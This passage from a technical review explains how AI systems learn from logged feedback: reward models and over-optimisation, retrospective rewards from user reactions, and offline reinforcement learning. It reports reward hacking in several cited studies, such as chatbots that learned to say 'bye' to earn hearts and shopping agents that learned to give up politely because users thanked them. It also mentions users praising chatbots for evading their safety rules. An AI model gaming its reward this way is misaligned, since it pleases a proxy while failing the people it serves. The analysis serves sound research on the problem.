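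Only the difference between the scores of replies to the same message affects the fit, so adding five points to both scores would change nothing. Scores for different messages may therefore not be comparable. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026), an account of Meta's social chatbots, reports that low average scores did not reliably identify the messages the chatbot handled badly, because the scores often reflected style or conversation length.

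### Rebuilding and reusing feedback from a log

Sometimes people give one rating for a long series of decisions. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, trained a model to divide such a rating into a reward for each step. The discounted rewards had to add up to the rating. Many divisions would meet that requirement, so the method also favoured giving similar rewards to similar situations and actions.

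One test used logs from 1,288 students who worked through 12 problems with a tutoring program. At each problem the program could offer hints, show the solution or leave the student to work alone, and the final score was the improvement between two exams. Gao and colleagues used the first four years' logs to predict the results of four policies deployed in the fifth. Using importance weighting, they got an average error of 0.57 with the rebuilt rewards, compared with 0.77 when the last step received the whole score. The rank correlation with the true order of the policies was 0.80 instead of 0.40. But the loss from choosing the top-ranked policy was no smaller (0.41 with the rebuilt rewards and 0.36 without, well within the noise), and four policies are too few to draw strong conclusions about ranking.

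The other test involved four Parkinson's patients with brain implants that adjusted their stimulation every two seconds. Each session had at least 300 decisions but only one overall score, based on the patient's satisfaction, hand speed and tremor. The rebuilt rewards again improved the estimates and rankings of six policies per patient, but most methods were about equally good at picking a policy. Clinicians had already screened out risky policies, so several of the remaining ones performed similarly.

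Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, asked whether rankings of one language model's replies could be used to evaluate another. They took 500 prompts with seven ranked replies each, treated Phi-3 as the logging policy, and evaluated mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3. A learned reward model (the *direct method*) worked well for pairs of replies, but mainly because preferences between the best two were often close to 50–50, so a constant guess would also have done well. For longer lists, a form of importance weighting was more accurate. In simulations, the direct method was also less accurate than weighting when the reward model could not represent the true preferences.

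### Why accuracy on the log is not enough

A reward model can be right on average and still overestimate the reward of a policy trained on it, because training favours the actions with the highest predictions. Suppose ten actions are each truly worth 0.50, and the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the ten predictions averages about 0.65, which is 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. A policy that picks that action therefore receives, on average, about 0.15 less reward than predicted. With 100 actions, the highest prediction would average about 0.75.

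The model may still be useful. If the true values also varied with a standard deviation of 0.10, the chosen action would have an average predicted value of 0.72 and an average true value of 0.61. The true value would be well above 0.50, but the gain would be only half of what the model predicted.

The problem is worse when the log contains few examples of some actions. Suppose again that all ten actions are worth 0.50, but nine are common in the log and have prediction errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, while one is rare and has a standard deviation of 0.20. The highest prediction among the nine will be about 0.53. The rare action's prediction will be higher than that about 44% of the time, even though the action is no better than the others, and in those cases it will average about 0.68.

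Testing the reward model on held-out cases from the same log would not reveal its errors on rare actions, because those cases mostly contain common ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, argues that the model must also be reliable for the outputs that training will favour.

*Over-optimisation* is the stage at which further increases in the predicted reward reduce the true one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it by letting a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judges, fitting a second reward model to its choices and training a policy against the second. The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve as

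d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities are from the original ones, and α and β depend on the reward model and its data. If α were 1 and β were 0.5, the true gain would peak at 1.36 when the divergence was 7.4, and be back to zero at about 55. The same curve also fitted methods that train a policy directly on preferences, so leaving out the separate reward model does not avoid the problem.

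### Reward models in deployed chatbots

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on logs from the Meta AI chatbot to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart. About 0.1% of replies get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to earn hearts, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the live rate of hearts.

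Han and colleagues then trained two new versions with different weights on the predicted hearts. In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one. Helpfulness scores, which came from another reward model, fell by 4% and 16%. Replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation. Per 100,000 replies, the version with the larger weight received about 28 extra hearts and produced about 2,100 extra replies containing "bye". Both versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions, which would be a serious fault in an assistant that needs to ask for missing details.

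The reward model correctly predicted that these changes would earn more hearts, but hearts were a poor measure of what the company wanted. Nie and colleagues describe a failure that looks more like an error in the reward model itself. They trained 15 generations of Meta's social chatbots, partly on conversations with earlier generations. On user conversations, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in the live test. On conversations from internal testers, the reward model scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time, which could have served as a warning.

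### How retraining changes the errors

Refitting the reward model on new logs corrects overestimates but can leave underestimates in place. In the first ten-action example, suppose the policy always takes the action with the highest prediction, and each deployment cycle reveals that action's true value. After the first cycle, the top prediction drops from about 0.65 to 0.50, so the policy moves to the next highest, at about 0.60. After about five cycles it has tried every action with a prediction above 0.50, and it never tries the rest. If one of those is really worth 0.60 but has a prediction of 0.45, retraining won't correct the prediction, because the logs will never include that action's true value. The lender that stopped lending to a good group made the same mistake.

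Even this partial correction requires real outcomes. If a model fills in a missing label and then trains on it, the new fit mostly reproduces the old guess. With a surrogate, the error may become apparent only when the long-term outcomes arrive, after several more deployment cycles.

Nie and colleagues' results show how quickly a reward model can become outdated. They tested successive models on choices between replies, where guessing would score 50%:

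| Latest training data | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each model did well on batches like those in its training data and much worse on later ones. Adding the new batch to the training data restored the model's accuracy without making it worse on old ones. Other things besides the chatbot also changed between batches, so the chatbot's influence on the data may explain only part of the drop.

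### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to collect fresh labels on the new policy's own outputs. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this, using a large reward model in place of human judges and 1,000 instructions per round. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Strong optimisation pushed the true score below zero after one round, but the score stayed positive after four. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. Restarting each round from the original policy lost earlier progress, but it was safer than continuing from the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover if it was badly over-optimised. Every round needs new labels, and pooling them makes each reward model slower to train than the last.

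An uncertainty penalty subtracts a multiple of the estimated error from each predicted reward, and it needs no new labels. In the example with one rare action, subtracting one standard deviation would lower that action's prediction from 0.68 to 0.48 and the best common action's from 0.53 to 0.51, so the policy would choose the common action. But the policy would make the same choice even if the rare action's true reward were 0.68, and the next log would then contain little evidence about that action.

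The penalty is only as good as the uncertainty estimate. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a fixed one on familiar data, then treats its errors on a new reply as a sign of unfamiliarity. This method takes little compute and reduced over-optimisation when choosing the best of several replies, but an unfamiliar reply is not necessarily bad. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces rewards where the predictions of several models differ or where human ratings vary. Reducing rewards where ratings vary could penalise replies that some people like very much and others dislike.

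An *ensemble* of reward models can supply the estimate of disagreement, or the policy can train on the ensemble's average or lowest score. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one. Taking the lowest score worked much better with larger reward models, where it performed almost as well as pooling all the labels, but it requires running every model on every reply. Ensembles also can't correct a mistake all their members share. For example, any model trained on Han and colleagues' data would probably learn that "bye" earns hearts.

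Another approach is to limit how far the policy moves. RLHF usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the original policy, but in the 2022 experiments this gave no measurable improvement in the true score at a given divergence, and stopping earlier would have done about as well. Nie and colleagues now treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. The next three versions kept to this limit and engagement improved again, though a limit based on one failure and a few successes is only a rule of thumb. A cautious limit also gives up real gains if the reward model is right. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier work often took the reward model as given, without examining how much movement its preference data could support. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that such limits need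 to be combined with changes to the reward itself, because limiting movement does not correct a bad reward.

Sigerson and colleagues recommend running at least some long experiments when using surrogates. A few are enough to check a surrogate index, but learning one entirely from experiments takes at least as many experiments as the index has components. Each experiment also keeps some users on the worse version for months. Even then, the index may not transfer. For example, a platform that finds a link between activity on day 7 and on day 60 could start sending notifications every seven days, which would raise day-7 activity without the usual effect on day-60 activity.

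A team can also replace each prediction with a range, as in the worst-case methods for loans. A range of two standard deviations either side of 0.50 would run from 0.10 to 0.90 for the rare action and from 0.46 to 0.54 for the common ones. A policy that maximises the worst case would choose a common action. The wide range shows that a few more random trials would be most informative for the rare action, but not whether that action is better.

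## Assigning rewards afterwards from user reactions and later outcomes

A reward model predicts how a decision will turn out, but a team can also wait and assign a *retrospective reward* based on a later outcome or a person's reaction. The customer-service assistant's log already uses retrospective rewards, because someone has to decide afterwards whether the assistant solved each customer's problem. A customer may click a thumbs-up, write "that worked", ask the same question again or never return.

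### Where the reward can come from

| Source | Typical delay | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Seconds, if the user gives one | Few users rate, and they disagree |
| Next message | One turn | Politeness, faults the user can't see, users who leave |
| Edit kept or undone | Minutes to hours | Users may keep a temporary fix |
| Final outcome, such as a returned purchase | Days to years | Many decisions may have contributed |
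| Model rereading the transcript | None once the conversation ends | Events outside the transcript, and the model's own mistakes |

Ratings, such as the thumbs-up data from ChatGPT that OpenAI has trained on, are the simplest source of rewards, but they are noisy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) reports how well people agreed when they judged machine translations. Even after filtering for reliability, five-point ratings scored 0.51 and choices between two translations scored 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Comparisons were less consistent than ratings, although people often find them easier. On one e-commerce site, feedback on translations was so noisy that the system could learn nothing from it.

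Follow-up messages are far more common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% were opening requests, 40% were new requests, and 5% repeated a request. Another 27% asked again with a correction or comment, about 21 times as many as the 1.25% that expressed praise or satisfaction.

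Automatic sorting of this kind makes many mistakes. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, to label every user message in whole conversations. Only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found 36% of the messages that were. Newer models would probably do better.

A programmer who accepts a faulty suggestion has to repair it before the program will work, and the repair shows both that the suggestion was wrong and what should replace it. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used such repairs to train Tencent's code-completion tool. When the tool makes a suggestion, the system records the code just before and just after the gap being filled, then waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. It treats whatever fills the gap by then as the right answer to the original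 request. A language model trims this text to the length of a sensible suggestion, and the completion model is trained to produce it directly.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Part of the rise came from improvements that Dong and colleagues made to the data pipeline during that time. Some training examples also taught the model to make no suggestion, which can raise the acceptance rate by itself, but the tool's share of all code written rose too, from 35.2% to 38.3%. The acceptance rate doesn't show that the accepted code was good, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer's final version may be a quick hack. Cursor also trains on rewards from its production users.

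Later outcomes can expose faults that nobody noticed at the time. A customer who thanks the assistant for booking a flight may cancel it a week later after noticing that the date is wrong. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, suggests learning from purchases, returns and cancellations, because people may thank an assistant out of politeness but seldom buy or return anything for that reason. The longer the delay, though, the harder it is to tell which of the assistant's actions caused the outcome.

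A model can also reread its own transcripts and write down what it has learned. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this at Microsoft on two text games whose rules the model had to discover. After a batch of games, the model writes a list of lessons. A copy with the lessons in its prompt then acts as a teacher, and the model learns to respond the same way without them. In a game about pushing a box onto a target, one round raised a small model's success rate from 7.5% to 21.4%. Using raw transcripts instead of lessons gave only 7.8%. Success kept rising when the team redeployed the improved model and repeated the process.

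The text feedback in these games shows whether each move was legal and whether it reached the goal. But a customer-service transcript may not show whether a refund went through, and a model that wrongly infers it issued one will learn the wrong lesson.

### Reading the next message as a verdict

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) tested their method over repeated deployment with real people. In their game, a person and a model look at the same ten abstract shapes. Over at most 20 turns, the person describes three to five of them for the model to select. The person can see which shapes the model selects, so their next message tends to show whether the selection was right.

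After each round of games, a language model reads the person's messages and labels each preceding action as positive or negative. It doesn't need to know which shape was right, only whether the person sounded satisfied, so even a model that plays badly can do this. The most successful version of the method then trains the player on the positive actions alone. It maximises the sum of

log p(action | conversation so far)

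over the actions that people seemed to approve of, and ignores the rest.

The success rate rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds of about 330 games each, compared with 100% for pairs of human players. To check whether people had become better at giving instructions, Chen and colleagues redeployed the original model alongside the final one. The original model succeeded in 33% of games, which rules out that explanation.

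The labels were also fairly clean. Human annotators reviewed 1,000 messages per round and judged the reaction positive or neutral in more than 90% of the cases the model had labelled positive. This held across rounds even though people's wording changed.

Training on negative labels as well made the results worse. Ten shapes allow about a thousand different selections, and a complaint rules out one of them without identifying the right one. One version that used complaints began to produce invalid commands.

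The method can't label the last action of a game, because no message follows it. With a customer-service assistant, it would be unable to label the first answer for any user who then closes the window, whether satisfied or fed up. This is another case of the selective labels problem, since the label is missing when the user doesn't reply, just as repayment is unobserved when a lender refuses a loan.

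### Turning complaints into better replies

A complaint about a chatbot's reply often says what would have been better. *Reinforcement learning from human interaction* (RLHI), which Jin and colleagues developed at Meta, uses that content as follows:

1. A language model finds messages in which a user asks again with a correction.
2. The model in training rewrites its earlier reply to take account of the correction.
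3. A reward model discards any rewrite that scores below the original reply, and a further filter removes low-quality examples.
4. Training makes the rewrite more likely relative to the original.

The last step uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which maximises the average of

log σ(β[log(p(rewrite) / p₀(rewrite)) − log(p(original) / p₀(original))]).

Here p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the starting model, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly changes in probability count. If training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, the term in brackets rises from 0 to log 4, or about 1.39. The model also sees a persona, which is a short summary of the user's past preferences.

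Many requests get no correction. For these, a second version of RLHI generates 64 replies to each, and a reward model given the persona picks the best and worst for DPO. Like any modelled reward, this one risks over-optimisation.

Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a fixed log from WildChat. A language model then compared the Llama model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama's win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0% with rewrites and to 51.3% with the second version. Ten human judges also preferred the trained models to the original Llama in nearly three quarters of comparisons.

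The users' corrections account for only 5.7 of the 19.5 points gained, since the win rate still reached 46.3% when the model rewrote its replies without seeing them. Without the quality filtering, the method gained only 2.5 points. The users were also reacting to replies that are no longer in the data, because the researchers had Llama reconstruct the assistant's side of each conversation to avoid training on ChatGPT's output.

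Liu and colleagues found more direct evidence that corrections can be misleading. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to requests that had drawn complaints, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained smaller models on the results. One of these models, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat data, scored 6.86 on a benchmark of short questions when the new replies used the complaints and 6.38 when they didn't. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them. Its WildBench score before this training was 26.0, so training on the complaint-based replies made it worse on that benchmark.

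Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unstated wishes may stop a model from following clear instructions closely. Suppose a user asks for a plot, then asks for a label on the y-axis. The second message may be a new request rather than a sign that the first reply was wrong. Training the model to add a label to every plot would help some users and annoy others.

### Comparing each word before and after the reaction

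*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from a version of itself that has extra information, in this case the user's next message. The method uses neither rewrites nor reward models.

The model first gives a reply as usual. The same model then looks at the request together with the user's next message, and computes how likely each token (a word or part of a word) of the old reply would now be. The training signal for a token is

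A = log p(token | conversation, next message) − log p(token | conversation),

where both probabilities also take account of the earlier tokens in the reply. Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely. On average, this moves the model towards the choices it would have made if it had known what the user would say.

For example, suppose the assistant starts a work email with "Hey", which had a probability of 20%, and the user asks for a more formal version. If the probability of "Hey" falls to 2% given that request, then A = log(0.02/0.20), or about −2.3. The name of the project may be equally likely with or without the request, so its A is near 0. A single complaint can thus penalise one word without penalising the rest of the email.

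Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about how users respond and how the model interprets their responses, the total signal for a reply equals the user's hidden reward plus a correction term. In practice, the signal depends on how well the model understands the user's next message. The signal was close to zero when that message was unrelated to the reply, though changes of topic sometimes counted as mild approval.

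The main test used a fixed log of about 14,000 WildChat conversations, selected because they contained feedback. The method couldn't use about 6,000 others in the same collection because they had no follow-up message. Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmarks, for example from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of replies. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on that test, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard maths and coding prompts. With randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B's gains were smaller, and its maths and coding score fell slightly.

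The logged replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The researchers didn't have their token probabilities, so they couldn't correct for the difference between the GPT models and the ones in training, and accepted a biased objective. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged replies cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9%, so the method did more than copy better models.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also updated models during conversations with simulated users. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, the updated Qwen3-4B beat the original more than 85% of the time. When the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model adapted. The same model played the user and judged the results, which probably made the task easier than pleasing a real person. The researchers warn that a user could steer such a system towards unsafe behaviour, because the method doesn't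 distinguish harmful requests from helpful corrections.

### How much a thank-you is worth

All these methods depend on users' reactions reflecting the quality of the result. Liu and colleagues found that people sometimes praise a chatbot for getting around its own safety rules. A more ordinary problem is that people often thank the assistant when it has failed.

Suppose an assistant attempts 100 tasks and completes 20. Users thank it after 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, which gives 18 thanked successes and 24 thanked failures. A thank-you is evidence of success, since it raises the chance of success from 20% to 43%. But if a model trains on every thanked attempt, 57% of its training examples will be failures.

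Failures outnumber successes four to one in this example, so even if users rarely thank the assistant for a failure, it will learn from many of them. To keep failures below 10% of the thanked attempts, users would have to thank the assistant after fewer than 2.5% of its failures. If the assistant completed 80 tasks instead of 20, the same users would thank it for 72 successes and 6 failures, and only 8% of the thanked attempts would be failures. Learning from thanks is therefore riskiest for a weak model, which has the most to learn. If training on thanked failures makes the model weaker, failures will make up an even larger share of the thanked attempts in the next batch.

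### Nightly learning over 127 simulated lives

Kongsilp tested what happens when such learning continues unattended. A small language model attempted 30 tasks a day. Each night, a judge selected some of the attempts as lessons, and the model trained on them along with lessons from recent nights. It used the updated weights the next day, so each day was a short deployment cycle. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", lasting from six days to a year.

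Most of them used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that fits a request. Purchases earn up to 100 points, and an attempt that earns fewer than 50 counts as a failure. The model, a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, took regular exams on 50 tasks that it never trained on. In the first experiment, only the source of the lessons varied:

| How the judge chose lessons | Average exam score on day 14 |
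|---|---|
| True outcome | 63.2 |
| User's clear verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| Model's own judgement | 27.0 |
| Model's own judgement, with the user's words | 23.1 |
| No learning | 14.2 |

The models that learned from their own judgements learned quickly at first. On day 7 they averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them, but by day 14 every model had fallen below its day-7 score. Five more runs used self-judgement with the user's words for a year and ended at an average of 5, with three at 0. A model that learned from true outcomes for a year ended at 61. Changing how the model stored its new learning didn't prevent the decline.

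Kongsilp then trained a separate model to interpret users' reactions, and kept it fixed so that the learner couldn't influence its own grades. The first version of this model did fairly well with a simulated user who reacted plainly. The next experiment used a more realistic simulated user, who might complain, give a vague answer, move on in silence or politely give up. Two of the five runs using the second version of the model reached 55 and 57 by day 14. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after one night and never recovered.

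On the first night, each of the three models had learned from one to three attempts in which it politely gave up. In one, a shopper wanted size 6.5 loafers and the model bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying. The reader gave the attempt the maximum score with 92% confidence. From then on the model rarely bought anything, so it kept producing failures for the reader to misjudge. At least 96% of what these three models learned came from failed attempts.

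The third version of the reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. If not, the model learned nothing from that reaction. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints that the reader mistook for success from 15.8% to 1.0%, but the reader also recognised fewer real approvals. This was not an independent test, because Kongsilp had designed this version after seeing the earlier collapses, and its labelling guide included a give-up almost identical to the one above.

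Four of the five lives with the new reader scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by the model that learned from true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up. The other four then fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They got only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the model that learned from true outcomes.

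The most obvious possible explanation is a shortage of lessons, but Kongsilp didn't test it directly. In the earlier experiment with plain-speaking users, several models kept their gains for two weeks on seven lessons or fewer. Limiting a model to two correct lessons a day for 60 days would help settle the question.

Across the 97 two-week WebShop lives that learned at least once, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The correlation weakens to −0.61 when the lives that used true outcomes are excluded.

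The first night gives cleaner evidence, because every model started from about the same level. In the 20 lives that used one of the three readers, seven models learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and that model never learned anything.

The model learned to press the buy button, but not to choose better products. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of exam tasks, and its purchases earned an average of 67 points. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it bought something in 99% of tasks, and its purchases averaged 63 points. A few examples can teach or destroy a habit this simple, but the results may differ for a subtler skill.

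Kongsilp also wrote the WebShop user's behaviour, so the rate of polite give-ups was a design choice. The comparison with true outcomes is also imperfect, because under every judge except true outcomes, failed attempts got a second try and the model trained on the successful retries. Larger models may be better at judging themselves and at reading people. The model that labelled the training data for the last two readers had 32 billion parameters, yet it mistook about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions for approval. Today's best models would probably misread fewer of them.

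### When the customer cannot see the result

Kongsilp's final experiment used the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, in which the assistant changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer never sees. Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, so Kongsilp had not designed the customer's reactions. Customers often sincerely thanked the assistant after it had used the wrong payment method or missed a detail. The reader correctly reported that they were satisfied, so better reading would not have helped.

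As a result, 80% of the lessons were failures that the customers had thanked the assistant for. Over 30 days, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned from them went from completing 23% of exam tasks to completing 4%. On airline tasks it fell from 25% to 2%, while models that learned from true outcomes finished at 35%. The 0.6-billion-parameter model fell from 21% to 15% overall.

The kind of task made a large difference. Before any learning, the reader found approval after 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones. Even with that gap, about half of the approved conversations would be failures at the larger model's initial success rate of 11%. In airline conversations, the reader found approval more often after failures (30%) than after successes (6%). One possible reason is that some airline requests break the rules, and the assistant succeeds only by refusing them.

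Correct labels didn't guarantee improvement either. Among the larger models, those that learned only from true successes dropped from 23% to 13% across all exam tasks. About three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, where they succeeded most often. Their airline scores rose, but their scores in telecom, which they never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. These results are rough, because each condition had only three lives and there was no comparison without learning. They suggest that training on a log of successes can narrow a model towards what it already does well.

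Kongsilp concludes that a system should learn from a user's judgment only when the user could check the result. By that standard, the shape-selection game was close to ideal, because players could see what the model had chosen. Programmers can run their code, though they may miss a security flaw. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom may have no way to tell whether the answer was right.

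### Checking the labels against true outcomes

A retrospective label can be wrong because the system misread the user or because the user was mistaken. A person who rereads the conversation can catch the first kind of error but may make the same mistake as the user. To catch the second kind, the team needs information the user didn't have, such as booking records, software test results or the findings of an expert who investigates the case.

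The team should check a random sample of cases from each label group, including cases where the user said nothing. In the 100-task example, checking only the thanked attempts would reveal the 24 thanked failures but miss the two successes that got no thanks. Sampling each kind of task separately would expose a case like the airline conversations, which an overall average could hide.

A small sample is enough to detect a serious problem. If 29 randomly chosen positive labels include no failures, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of all its positive labels are failures. If one of the 29 is a failure, the team has to extend the sample to 46 labels and find no more failures to reach the same conclusion.

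Checked cases can also supply better reward values. Eighteen of the 42 thanked attempts succeeded, so each thanked attempt gets a reward of 0.43. Two of the 58 attempts without thanks succeeded, so each of those gets 0.03. Over all 100 attempts these rewards average 0.20, the true success rate, whereas counting every thank-you as a success would give 0.42.

These values go out of date when the policy changes. Suppose the next version completes no more tasks but is more pleasant, so users thank it after 60% of its failures. It would receive 66 thank-yous per 100 attempts. Estimating its success rate from the old reward values would give 29%, when the true rate is still 20%. Training a policy to earn thanks encourages this kind of change, so the team needs a fresh sample of true outcomes after each deployment.

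## Training a new policy on the log

Once each logged decision has a reward, whether observed, modelled or assigned afterwards, a team can train a new policy on the log. If each case has only one decision, the team can estimate the average reward of each action and favour the best. If decisions follow one another, the value of an action also depends on what the new policy does next, which may be an action the logging policy never took.

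### How an overestimate spreads

*Q-learning* estimates a number Q(s, a) for every action in every state. It stands for the expected return from taking action a in state s and then choosing the best action at each later step. Suppose the log shows that action a in state s earned a reward r and led to state s′. Training then moves Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in s′. Some of those actions may never appear in the log, so their values are guesses that a neural network has extrapolated from other cases. The mistakes in these guesses are known as *extrapolation error*, and taking the maximum favours the guesses that are too high.

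For example, suppose the customer-service assistant has asked a question and the customer has replied with an order number. In the log, the assistant always looked up the order next, which solved 60% of these cases. It never issued an immediate refund, though it could have. The network estimates that a refund would solve 90% of these cases, but the true rate is 30%. With γ = 1 and no reward until the case ends, the target for asking the question becomes 0.90 instead of 0.60. The error spreads to any earlier state from which the assistant can reach this one. The trained policy asks its question, issues a refund and solves 30% of cases, whereas answering at once would have solved 50%.

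A policy learning by live trial and error would issue a few refunds, get poor results, and lower its estimate of their value. Offline training can't correct the estimate because the log contains no refunds. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment with a simulated running robot in which the policy's real return rose early in training and then fell sharply. Larger datasets generally didn't prevent the fall, so it was not ordinary overfitting.

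*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* simulates a shop that has 20 periods to sell 30 perishable items and chooses one of ten prices each period. Q-learning on a log of 500 selling seasons earned 24.7% of the best possible return, while copying the logged prices earned 96.8%. The gap is somewhat exaggerated because the Q-learning program deliberately omitted a standard stabilising technique, which would have reduced the error but not eliminated it.

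### Limiting the damage

*Imitation*, or behavioural cloning, avoids the problem by not estimating values at all. It trains the policy to maximise the average of

log p(a | s)

over the logged decisions, which makes the policy choose as the log did. Imitation can improve on the logging policy if the team first discards the decisions that turned out badly, as in the shape-selection game.

A *policy constraint* lets the new policy pursue high values but keeps it close to the logging policy p₀. The usual form maximises the average Q while limiting a distance between the two policies, such as the KL divergence. If training instead subtracts α times the KL divergence, the best policy has a simple formula:

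p(a | s) is proportional to p₀(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a)/α).

The assistant's logging policy asked before answering 10% of the time, and the estimated values are 0.60 for asking and 0.50 for answering at once. The new policy would ask before answering 23% of the time with α = 0.1 and 94% of the time with α = 0.02. An action that the logging policy never took keeps a probability of zero, however high its estimated value.

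Batch-constrained Q-learning ignores any action whose logging probability is below a set fraction of the most common action's. With a threshold of 0.2, it would rule out asking first, because that action's 10% probability is only 0.11 times the most common action's 90%. Implicit Q-learning estimates the best value using only the actions in the log.

*Pessimism* changes the values themselves, in the simplest version by subtracting a penalty that shrinks as the number of logged cases grows. Subtracting two standard errors from each success rate gives 0.50 for asking first and 0.47 for answering at once, so the assistant would still ask. Subtracting four would give 0.40 and 0.43, so it would answer at once. Pessimism is attractive in theory because the guaranteed limit on the loss depends on how well the log covers the best policy's decisions, so the log doesn't also have to cover bad ones.

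Counting cases is impractical when almost every state is unique, as it is in conversation. *Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) adds a term to the training loss instead:

α[log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, logged action)],

where the sum is over all actions. Reducing the first part pushes down whichever actions have the highest estimates, while the second part holds up the action in the log. An unlogged action with a high estimate is pushed down with nothing to hold it up. CQL earned 92.6% of the optimum in the pricing simulation. It needed careful tuning, since larger values of α made the policy copy the logged action in most states.

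A team can also fit a model of the environment that predicts the reward and next state, and train the policy on it. The policy may learn to exploit the model's mistakes, just as a chatbot exploits a reward model's. One remedy is to subtract an uncertainty penalty from each predicted reward, as with reward models. Another is to apply a CQL-style penalty to the actions the policy tries in the model.

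*Importance-weighted policy gradients* adjust the policy directly, without needing a value for every action. For each logged decision, training changes the policy's parameters in the direction

w × return × ∇ log p(a | s),

where ∇ log p(a | s) is the change that makes the logged action more likely, and w is the importance weight p(a | s)/p₀(a | s). If the new policy asks first 80% of the time, each logged question has a weight of 8 and each immediate answer has a weight of 0.22. The weights correct for how rarely the old policy asked.

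Over a sequence of decisions, the weights multiply. Twenty steps with a weight of 2 each multiply to about a million, so a single lucky conversation could dominate training. Using only the current step's weight avoids this but introduces bias, because the two policies reach different states. Levine and colleagues conclude that importance weighting works best when the new policy departs only slightly from the old one.

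YouTube's recommender used this kind of correction in 2019. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *A General Offline Reinforcement Learning Framework for Interactive Recommendation*, criticise the approach for its high variance and for remaining biased if the logging policy never shows some items that the best policy would. They add that recommendation logs often come from an unknown mixture of past policies, which makes the propensities hard to estimate afterwards.

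The methods therefore need different things from a log:

| Method | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| Imitation | Mostly good decisions; rewards are optional |
| Policy constraint | Rewards, and enough data to estimate the logging policy if its probabilities are missing |
| Pessimistic values | Rewards, and at least some examples of the good actions |
| Penalised environment model | Rewards, next states and enough variety to show what different actions do |
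| Importance-weighted gradients | Rewards and accurate propensities, with no useful action at zero |

### When to copy the log

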